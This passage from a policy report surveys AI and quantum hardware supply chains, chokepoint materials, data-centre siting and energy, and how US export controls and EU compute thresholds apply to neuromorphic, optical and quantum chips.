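The United States has the strongest position in lasers and quantum hardware. In March 2026, Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum, which make optical components. Coherent is doubling its indium phosphide capacity in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Lumentum has bought a factory from the radio-chip maker Qorvo, according to TechInsights' *Is Indium Phosphide the Semiconductor of the Future?* (2026). GlobalFoundries makes silicon photonics in New York State, including chips for PsiQuantum, which wants to build quantum computers that use single particles of light. IBM makes its quantum chips on 12-inch wafers at the research complex in Albany.

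Taiwan keeps its central role because TSMC makes the processors and packages the optics beside them. Two smaller Taiwanese firms, VPEC and LandMark Optoelectronics, grow the thin crystal layers used to make lasers, and both depend on imported indium phosphide wafers.

Europe's strength is in research and specialist foundries. Besides imec, it has SMART Photonics in the Netherlands, which upgraded its line to 4-inch indium phosphide wafers in 2024 (The Star, *China’s photonic chip debut to power AI, 6G and quantum computing push*, 2025). Thema Foundries plans to convert a former power-chip factory, the last chip factory in Belgium, to photonics. Finland has IQM, which makes superconducting quantum processors in its own factory, and Bluefors, the leading maker of the refrigerators these processors need.

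Japan's main role is supplying materials, through Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals, though Fujitsu also builds superconducting quantum computers with the research institute RIKEN. In Australia, the federal and Queensland governments agreed in 2024 to put A$940 million into PsiQuantum, which plans a large machine in Brisbane, but the machine's chips would come from New York State. Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney makes its own chips in small numbers.

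China's first factory for optical quantum computers opened in Shenzhen in November 2025 and is meant to make dozens of machines a year, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Nation's 1st dedicated optical quantum computer factory begins production in Shenzhen* (2025). Its owner, QBoson, builds specialised machines that solve optimisation problems but can't run the long error-corrected calculations of a fault-tolerant computer.

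### New chokepoints

Optical links and most optical processors need indium phosphide for their lasers. LEDinside's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) reports that pluggable modules and co-packaged optics both depend on it.

Few firms make indium phosphide wafers. In June 2026 Chen and Mo reported in *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* that Sumitomo and AXT together make almost 80% of them, and JX about 10%. Global Semi Research, an analyst newsletter, gives shares of about 42% for Sumitomo, 36% for AXT and 13% for JX. Although AXT is an American company, it makes most of its wafers in China, where it needs an export licence to ship them abroad.

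The average price of a 6-inch wafer has risen 250% to $5,000 since the licences began in February 2025, and Lumentum has sold its output through 2028. The main problem is that wafers aren't arriving; the price alone would hardly matter. If a laser took up half a square millimetre, a 6-inch wafer would hold about 35,000 of them, and each would contain 14 cents' worth of wafer.

China also produces 70% of the world's indium, but control of the raw metal gives much less leverage than control of the wafers. A 3-inch wafer contains about 10 grams of indium. Global Semi Research puts the combined capacity of the three largest makers at about 1.3 million wafers a year. If all of those were 3 inches across, they would contain about 13 tonnes of indium, out of a world output of roughly 1,000 tonnes. The share would still be small even counting the large amount of material wasted in growing crystals.

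A new wafer plant takes two to three years to come online, and DIGITIMES reports that certification in Japan can take up to 18 months. Demand will probably grow meanwhile, because replacing copper inside racks with optical links would require many more lasers. Co-packaged designs can reduce that number by sharing one laser among several channels. Chinese wafer makers such as Yunnan Germanium are expanding quickly but sell mainly within China.

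China has around 42% of the world's thin-film lithium niobate capacity, according to All About Industries, but only about 4% of the market for the fastest laser chips. A Chinese optical industry would therefore have plenty of modulators but too few of its own lasers. Lithium niobate is also easier to do without than indium phosphide, because silicon modulators do the same job at lower speed.

By common estimates, China produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium and 60% of its refined germanium. Some lasers use gallium arsenide, and silicon photonics uses germanium in its light detectors, as the Xi'an line does. Each chip contains only minute amounts of these metals. Optical fibre, whose core contains germanium, uses far more. Other countries could produce both metals as by-products of refining aluminium and zinc. In October 2025 the American government announced that it would invest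 in a gallium refinery in Western Australia with a capacity of 100 tonnes a year.

Superconducting quantum computers have a chokepoint of their own in helium-3. A dilution refrigerator cools the chip to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero by mixing helium-3, a rare form of the gas, with ordinary helium. Nearly all helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the United States and Russia made for nuclear weapons. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a kilogram yields in one year

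$$1000 \times \left(1 - 2^{-1/12.3}\right) \approx 55\ \text{grams}$$

of helium-3, or about 400 litres of gas. If a large refrigerator held 30 litres, that would fill 13 of them. The gas stays in the refrigerator and can be reused, but a big increase in the number of machines would soon run into the supply. Computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms, such as Quantinuum's, don't need helium-3.

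| Material or part | Needed for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, for comparison | leading-edge chips | ASML, 100% |
| Indium phosphide wafers | lasers | Sumitomo and AXT almost 80%, JX about 10% |
| Indium | indium phosphide | China 70% |
| Thin-film lithium niobate | fast modulators | China about 42% of capacity |
| Fastest laser chips | optical links | Chinese firms about 4%, the rest mainly American and Japanese |
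| Gallium | some lasers | China about 98% |
| Germanium | detectors, fibre, phase-change memory | China about 60% |
| Helium-3 | superconducting quantum computers | mainly American and Russian tritium |

### Whether dependence would spread out or only move

Economists measure a market's concentration by adding the squares of its suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly, such as ASML's in EUV, scores 10,000. Indium phosphide wafers score about 3,200 by company and about 4,300 by place of manufacture, with all of AXT's wafers counted in China. American merger rules treat any score above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so optical hardware would replace a monopoly with a market that is still well above that threshold.

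The new chokepoints should be easier to break. A competitor could set up and certify an indium phosphide plant in about four years, far less time than EUV took to develop. A government that held back wafers could delay data centres for a few years, but it would also give its rivals a reason to build plants elsewhere. Indium phosphide supply is therefore a serious problem for the late 2020s, but it is doubtful that it will still be one in 2046.

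Digital neuromorphic chips would spread dependence most widely, because several foundries in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Europe and China can make chips at 12 to 28 nanometres, and no rare material limits production. They would need a lot of silicon, though, since a large model takes hundreds of chips like NorthPole. In-memory chips with dense memory could use less, but only a few foundries would master the new memory cells at first, and a customer that had calibrated its models for one foundry's cells couldn't easily switch to another's.

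Optical processors would mostly shift dependence among suppliers rather than reduce it. The optics could come from dozens of factories, but the best electronics and the memory would still come from today's suppliers, and the lasers would come from a small, new group. Optical links, the most likely of these technologies to reach volume production, add the laser suppliers to the existing chain without removing anyone. Nvidia depends on TSMC for both the switch chip and the optics in every co-packaged switch it sells.

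## Where the machines would run

A new kind of chip could come from factories in many countries and still end up in the data centres that already hold most AI compute. It would spread AI computing to other places only if it removed the constraints that keep it there. In 2026 the main constraint is electricity, but chip supply, law and public money also influence where data centres are built, and a more efficient chip would not change those.

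### What decides a site

American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average electricity generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Few countries could host AI on the American scale, though many could supply one or two large sites.

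Even where a country generates enough power, getting it to a site takes years. Developers in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market, wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and the average wait in the Netherlands can reach ten, according to a 2025 IEA study reported by Latitude Media. Dublin's grid operator had stopped signing new agreements until 2028. The IEA estimated that building a transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years. Equipment is also delayed. In May 2026 a large transformer took 128 weeks on average to arrive, and some buyers of gas turbines faced a seven-year wait, according to Quartz.

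Some developers avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas plants. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants will supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site that relies on its own plant has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

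In China the supply of chips matters more than the supply of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 170 megawatts. By Meta's planning figures, Nvidia's GB200s would do nearly three times as much work per megawatt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in the region that could eventually draw a gigawatt. But the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, TechNode (2026) reports.

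Distance from users matters much less than people tend to expect. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50, while a leading model needs around 10 seconds to write a thousand words. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games are exceptions. Even so, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows from IEA data that 19 of 21 big American sites now being built are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. One likely reason is the need for workers, as OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 in July 2025.

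Land costs little compared with the buildings and equipment on it, but neighbours can block a project. Racks that draw over 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and many cooling systems evaporate water to remove heat. In February 2026 residents of Johor, a Malaysian data-centre hub, protested against the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

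War has recently become a consideration in where to put data centres, and in March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks did not end the region's ambitions. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argues that the Gulf was probably never going to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. Electricity costs more in the Emirates than in the United States, and companies may plan sites there partly to win Gulf investors.

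### Sites chosen by governments

Governments can pay for sites that the market would not choose. China's "East Data, West Computing" policy directs data centres to eight national hubs, many of them inland. One is Inner Mongolia, which has strong winds, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026).

The European Union plans up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres that would each serve companies, universities and public bodies. The European Commission opened bidding in July 2026 and hopes to raise at least €30 billion. Up to €10 billion of that would be public money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time at the sites jointly. Ireland is one of them, despite Dublin's pause on grid connections.

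An earlier, informal call for AI gigafactories drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in ten countries from Portugal to Finland (ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*). A single bid may cover several places. Telia and Nokia's consortium would spread one gigafactory over Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn region in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a site in Sweden, to draw on several sources of low-carbon power (TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*).

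The €30 billion (about $34 billion) is small by American standards. At Epoch AI's prices, a very large project costs about $15 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia racks and $9 billion per gigawatt for buildings. The money would therefore pay for 1.4 gigawatts, or 200 megawatts for each of the seven sites. Microsoft's planned Fairwater site alone would need 3.3 gigawatts.

Funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is also uncertain, with only about €1 billion of EU money committed so far, and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). The tender requires an even split between training models and running them, but industry experts put demand at about 30% training and 70% use (Fakti, *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*). The Commission has extended the deadline for the larger projects to 30 December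 2026 and expects to choose winners in early 2027 (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*).

### What a tenfold saving would do

No new technology has yet been shown to make whole AI systems anywhere near ten times as energy-efficient. If one did, and demand for computing stayed fixed, a site that drew 1 gigawatt would draw 100 megawatts. A 30-gigawatt load, which would take 90% of British generation, would fall to 3 gigawatts, or 9%. Many more places would then have enough power to host AI computing.

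If power is the limit, the owner of the 1-gigawatt site would instead fill it with ten times as much computing and stay put. Which of these happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity *e*, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the cost of computing falls *g*-fold, people use *g<sup>e</sup>* times as much. Each unit of computing also needs *g* times less energy, if energy falls in step with cost, so total energy use changes by a factor of

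$$\frac{g^{e}}{g} = g^{\,e-1}$$

| Elasticity *e* | Change in computing, *g* = 10 | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

An elasticity above 1 means that efficiency raises energy use, which economists call a rebound above 100%, or the Jevons paradox.

Recent history looks like that case. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Taken literally, those two numbers imply an elasticity of about 1.2. But much of the growth came from better models and new uses, which would have attracted customers even at the old price, so the figure doesn't measure how people respond to price.

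The formula also assumes that cost falls as fast as energy use, and it doesn't, because most of the cost of AI computing is hardware. Epoch AI models a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and puts its total cost at about $8.5 billion a year. The model's inputs for electricity are a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and an overhead of 14% for cooling and other losses:

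$$10^{6}\ \text{kW} \times 1.14 \times 0.71 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times \$0.0834 \approx \$0.59\ \text{billion}$$

That is 7% of the total. A site that drew less power would also need a smaller building and less cooling. The building and cooling cost $9 billion per gigawatt. Spread over the building's life at the model's annual rate of 13%, that adds about $1.2 billion a year, or 14% of the total. Most of the remaining 79% is servers and networking.

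If the new chips cost as much per unit of computing as the old ones, a tenfold energy saving would cut energy from 21% of the original cost to about 2% and leave the other 79% unchanged. Computing would become only about 19% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, computing use would rise by 37%, and energy use would fall to about 14% of its old level. For the rebound to cancel the saving, the elasticity would have to be about 11, which is implausible for any product.

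The owner of the 1-gigawatt site could still fill it with ten times as much computing, but would have to buy ten times as much hardware, raising the annual bill from $8.5 billion to about $69 billion. That might be worthwhile where power is the bottleneck and customers are waiting for compute. But a rebound on the scale shown in the table would require the new chips to be much cheaper to buy as well as to run. Chips from older factories might be cheap enough if it didn't take hundreds of them to hold one model.

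Compute sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the largest site is doubling every ten months. At either rate, growth would cancel out a one-off tenfold saving in less than three years.

Power may also be a temporary constraint. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) projects that American AI sites could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, close to the 120 that all American industry averaged in 2025. But Ostrovsky thinks the supply will probably keep up, because operators who can pay for the chips can pay for the power. A ten-year wait for a grid connection matters a great deal in 2030, but by 2046 a country that wanted the machines would have had time to build the lines. An efficient chip would therefore have the most effect on location if it arrived soon, and in countries with small grids.

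### Training, serving and devices

Training the largest models is easier at a few big sites because the chips must exchange results constantly, but distance is less of an obstacle than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Each site would be beside a gas plant with spare capacity.

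Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data for about five seconds. The sites then combine the corrections they have calculated for each weight. With 72 trillion weights at 16 bits each, a link of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second, and light that covers 200,000 kilometres a second in fibre, this takes

$$\frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16}{6 \times 10^{15}} + \frac{4{,}800}{200{,}000} \approx 0.19 + 0.02 = 0.22\ \text{seconds}$$

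so the exchange would slow training by less than 5% even if the chips did nothing in the meantime. The network would cost about $410 million, against $150 billion for the racks.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer training on one campus as long as they can find the power, because long links add points of failure, each site needs its own permits, and some future training method might need faster communication than fibre between cities allows. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects them to split the work between sites. A tenfold efficiency gain would let a 10-gigawatt run fit on one 1-gigawatt campus. More countries could then host such a run, but any one company would have less reason to split it.

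Running finished models can be spread across many sites much more easily than training them, because each user's request is independent of the others. But it may still be concentrated in large sites, which make better use of memory by combining requests from many users. DeepSeek, for example, intends to use its chips in Inner Mongolia, far from China's coastal cities, for serving users rather than training.

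AI hardware that drew less power per rack could run in more buildings. Ordinary data centres commonly supply about 10 kilowatts to a rack, a tenth of what Nvidia's 72-GPU rack draws. IBM's 84-card NorthPole system drew almost exactly 10 kilowatts while serving a model with 8 billion weights. Such hardware could go into existing server rooms in cities without a spare gigawatt of electricity, as long as a small model and a few dozen simultaneous users were enough. Optical processors are better suited to busy central sites, because their lasers draw power even when the processors are idle.

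Neuromorphic chips are best suited to computing on devices. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* mentions a study in which Intel's Loihi 2 combined data from several sensors with 30 times less energy than a GPU, but predicts that the chips will remain a niche complement to GPUs. A robot or camera that processes its own data does that computing wherever it is, without a data centre.

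Moving AI tasks to devices such as phones would take little load off data centres, because the tasks that could move soonest are the ones that use the least power now. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. Video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, and their models are far too large for a phone.

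### Where quantum computers go

Quantum computers are located in different places because electricity hardly limits them yet. A superconducting machine and its refrigerator draw tens of kilowatts. An error-corrected machine will draw more, but nobody has built one large enough to measure how much.

Many quantum computers are on their makers' own sites. IBM runs quantum data centres in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Ehningen, Germany, and plans to build its 200-logical-qubit machine at Poughkeepsie. Others are next to supercomputers at public laboratories. The Japanese institute RIKEN has an IBM machine in Kobe next to its Fugaku supercomputer, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ordered a quantum computer from the Finnish company IQM in 2025. EuroHPC, the EU body that also runs the gigafactory tender, has put quantum computers into supercomputing centres in Poznań and Ostrava.

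Government money has attracted the largest planned machines. PsiQuantum plans a machine in Brisbane backed by Australian public money, and it is the main tenant of a quantum park that Illinois is funding on a former steelworks site in Chicago.

Quantum computers need a quiet building, shielding from vibration and stray magnetic fields, and staff who can keep refrigerators, lasers or vacuum chambers running. The conventional computers that interpret the error checks must also be close by. A superconducting machine runs a cycle of error checks in about half a microsecond, and a signal travels only about 100 metres through fibre in that time, so a distant computer would delay every step that depended on its result.

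Users of quantum computers can be anywhere, because an ordinary internet connection easily carries the small inputs and short answers of quantum problems. A few machines could serve the whole world, so quantum computing could end up in even fewer places than AI computing, with the locations chosen by whoever pays for the buildings.

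## Who would control the supply

Governments already decide which countries and companies may buy the best AI chips. Sastry and colleagues attribute this power to four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep a chip from a buyer) and quantifiable, and a few firms dominate its supply. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) bases the case for regulating compute on the first three properties and warns that the supply may not stay concentrated.

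### The four properties in the new hardware

| Hardware | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital accelerators | yes | yes | yes | very |
| Digital neuromorphic chips | in data centres, not in devices | less, since many factories can make them | yes, but peak speed is misleading | little |
| Memristor crossbars | in data centres, not in devices | yes, while few foundries master the cells | poorly | probably, at first |
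| Optical processors | yes | partly, through lasers and electronics | poorly | partly |
| Optical links | only as part of a cluster | partly, through lasers and packaging | yes, in bits per second | yes |
| Quantum computers | not by power use | yes | yes, but not in units that matter for AI | yes |

Detecting large AI computing sites relies partly on their power use. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, or roughly 17 megawatts for the whole building using Epoch AI's overhead figures. Hardware ten times as efficient would need 1.7 megawatts for the same computing, an ordinary load for a factory. But no new technology has come close to such a gain across a whole system.

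Excluding buyers gets harder as more factories become able to make a chip. But the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can claim authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Most older factories outside China contain American machines too, so moving production from Taiwan to a 22-nanometre line in Europe wouldn't necessarily end American control.

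### The American chip rules in December 2026

BIS scores AI chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) defines as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. An Nvidia H100 does about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It does twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

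The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

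Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Federal Register (2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer, that shipments to China won't exceed half of those to American users, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips.

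The day after BIS released the rule, President Trump announced a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips not meant for the American supply chain, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

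In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to rented computing. It had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply listed chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rented about a fifth of their compute abroad that month.

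The rule also applies to chips already installed if their operator later starts providing such access (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to the roughly 40 countries that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts under earlier rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies.

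Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require ways of tracking exported chips. None is law yet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the push partly to allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China.

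### How the formula scores unconventional chips

The published speeds of the new chips give these scores:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| IBM's NorthPole | 208 | 8 | about 1,670 |
| Lightmatter's optical processor | 65.5 | 16 | about 1,050 |
| Intel's Loihi 2 | 0.66 | 8 | about 5 |

The NorthPole score assumes that IBM counts multiplications and additions separately, as most datasheets do. NorthPole's performance density is about 2.1, too low for a chip with that score to fall into either category. Loihi 2 scores so low because the rules use a chip's speed on dense tables of numbers, whereas Loihi gets its advantage from skipping calculations.

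The memory limit from January also fits these designs badly, because it applies to external memory and NorthPole uses none while it runs a network. External bandwidth is a good guide to how fast a GPU generates answers, but it does not indicate the speed of a chip that stores its weights internally.

The TPP of a faster analog chip would be harder to determine, because it depends on bit length, and a beam of light or an electric current has none. An optical processor might do 500 trillion operations a second with 4-bit input converters, weights accurate to 8 bits, and software that uses a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor. Its TPP could be 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000, depending on which length counts, and only the last is above the 4,800 threshold.

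A second problem is how the entry's wording applies to analog chips. The entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", and an explanatory note lists in-memory processors among the examples. Nearly every analog chip contains some digital circuits. But the formula adds up the performance of "processing units", and it is unclear from the text whether an analog array counts as one.

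The first version of the rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was clearer. A separate clause covered analog units and multiplied their speed by 8, whatever their accuracy, and a note named units that use memristors, photonics or spikes. The imaginary optical processor would have scored 4,000 under that clause. BIS removed the clause a year later when it rewrote the entry around TPP. It described the rewrite as a simplification, after companies had complained that the old calculation was ambiguous. BIS could restore a similar clause with a single new rule, in far less time than it would take to bring a fast analog chip to market.

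An older entry on the same list already covers some of these machines, regardless of speed. It controls "optical computers", whose logic elements must be optical devices directly coupled to one another, and "neural computers", whose hardware can change its own connections in response to earlier data. An optical crossbar that uses light for both weighting and adding seems to fit the first definition better than Lightmatter's processor, which holds its weights in electronic circuits. Loihi and SpiNNaker may fit the second because they can learn on the chip. NorthPole probably doesn't, because its weights come from training on GPUs.

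Rules on who may design chips could matter more to new firms than the formula. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved its designer. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) sets the deadline to apply for approval at 31 December 2026. Applicants from most allied countries can count as authorised in the meantime, but Israeli firms can't, according to Holland & Knight. Nvidia and IBM already have approval, so the burden falls mainly on start-ups that want to use the same factories.

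### Controls on photonics, quantum computers and materials

American controls on lithography machines mostly don't cover the ones that photonics needs. BIS calculates the finest feature a machine can print as 0.25 times the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture. It controls deep-ultraviolet machines that reach 45 nanometres or less if they also align successive patterns precisely enough. The best deep-ultraviolet machines reach about 36 nanometres (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). A machine from the 1990s generation reaches about 78, which is fine enough for waveguides but too coarse for this control to apply.

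Other entries do cover photonics. One controls reactors that grow crystal layers from elements such as indium and phosphorus, a step in making lasers. Another controls fast, low-loss, low-voltage modulators, but only those designed for analog signals. That entry therefore fits the modulators in some optical processors better than the modulators in optical links, which carry digital data.

The United States added quantum computers to its export control list in September 2024. The rule covers machines whose error rate for operations between two physical qubits is at or below a limit, which rises with the number of working qubits. The limit is one error in 10,000 operations for machines with 34 to 99 qubits and one in 1,000 for those with 100 to 199. It keeps rising for larger machines, and those with 2,000 or more qubits are controlled whatever their error rate. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits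 and an error rate of about 8 in 10,000, so the rule doesn't cover it. It would be covered if it had two more qubits and the same error rate.

These limits suit the concerns behind controls on quantum computers, such as code-breaking and military research. They are almost useless for judging a machine's value for AI, which depends on logical qubits, speed and data loading.

China's export controls are based on materials rather than performance. Exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium since 2023 and for indium phosphide since February 2025. These controls apply whatever the buyer makes from a wafer, so they also cover wafers for new types of chip, but buyers can avoid them by getting wafers from another country.

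### Counting operations in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would reach it in about twelve days.

Ansari objects that the threshold stays fixed while the compute used for the largest models doubles about every six months. The law lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. Developers also report their own totals, and no government has an independent technical way to check them. The United States had a reporting rule based on compute until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The rule also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about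 100,000 H100s.

New hardware would make it harder to define an operation. When a current passes through a memristor, the crossbar multiplies two quantities, but neither is a floating-point number. Regulators could count the equivalent digital operations, as engineers do when they rate analog chips, but that count can vary a lot. For example, the two counts published for the ACCEL vision chip differ by a factor of fifteen.

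The count would be meaningless for a quantum computer. At 10,000 logical steps a second, the machine would perform about 3 × 10¹¹ steps in a year, roughly one 30-trillionth of the threshold. The law's presumption would therefore not apply even if the machine used an exponential speed-up to train a useful model.

Training still happens almost entirely on GPUs and TPUs, so for now the threshold captures what it was meant to. A threshold for running models would have these problems sooner, because neuromorphic and optical chips would first be useful for that.

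### Rules built into the chips

Governments could also require hardware that reports or limits its own use. Ansari assesses 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter on the chip that counts its operations. No working prototype exists, although the H100 already has counters that engineers use for debugging. One proposed design would put 10,000 security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. The blocks would use at most 400 million transistors in total, or 0.5% of the number in an H100.

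Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the chips to be in use. A programme started at the end of 2026 would therefore take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that a few manufacturers could still build them into nearly every advanced chip for about the same 5.5 to 8 years, and that this period is already getting shorter.

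Neuromorphic and optical processors are unlikely to close that window before 2034, because they have less than a thousandth of the data-centre market. The growth of China's separate chip industry is a more immediate threat. After 2034 the new hardware could matter more, because a meter designed for a GPU wouldn't work in a crossbar. A crossbar has no instruction for each multiplication, so designers would have to count readings at its converters and correct for array size and precision. Each kind of hardware would need its own meter, which would probably take years to develop.

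### Whether the incumbents absorb the newcomers

Large chip companies have so far bought or licensed promising alternatives rather than lost business to them. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a start-up whose digital chips keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, much as NorthPole does. Groq's founder and other staff moved to Nvidia. The price was reportedly $20 billion, about six weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the 2025 rate.

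The same is happening in optical links. AMD bought the photonics start-up Enosemi in May 2025, and in December the chip designer Marvell agreed to pay $3.25 billion for Celestial AI. Nvidia gained a stake in the laser supply by investing in Coherent and Lumentum, without buying either company.

Incumbents have good reasons to buy hardware start-ups. Their profit margins give them cash, and they already have the customers, software and orders at TSMC that a start-up lacks. If a better multiplier improves only part of a machine, the company that sells the whole machine is the natural buyer. An acquisition can also speed up a technology by giving it a first large customer.

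Newcomers have more room in quantum computing because it requires very different skills and suppliers. IonQ, a specialist American company, agreed in June 2025 to pay about $1.1 billion for its British rival Oxford Ionics. IBM and Google build their own machines, while Nvidia has taken small stakes in Quantinuum and PsiQuantum. The companies that control quantum computers in 2046 may still have little influence over AI if those machines do almost none of its computing.

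Countries could gain more control over the supply even where companies don't. American firms can't easily buy a Chinese start-up, and export controls keep their best products out of China. Chinese start-ups therefore need to beat only the chips available there, which don't include the latest GPUs, so an optical or neuromorphic chip could enter commercial use in China years before it could compete in the United States.

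### Do controls speed up the alternatives?

Critics of export controls argue that cutting off a customer creates a competitor. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman cites a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He sees the same pattern in AI chips, since Huawei's shipments of accelerators in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

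Companies had similarly warned BIS in 2023 that foreign firms would redesign products to leave out American technology. BIS kept the scope of its rules but said it would watch for signs of this.

Supporters of controls reply that the alternatives are too slow to matter. Even if all of Huawei's 572,000 chips were as fast as its Ascend 910C, they would equal about 460,000 H100s, while Nvidia shipped nearly 3 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. The comparison with satellites is also imperfect, because other countries already had the parts to build them. China still lacks EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, and its photonics programme hasn't removed either shortage.

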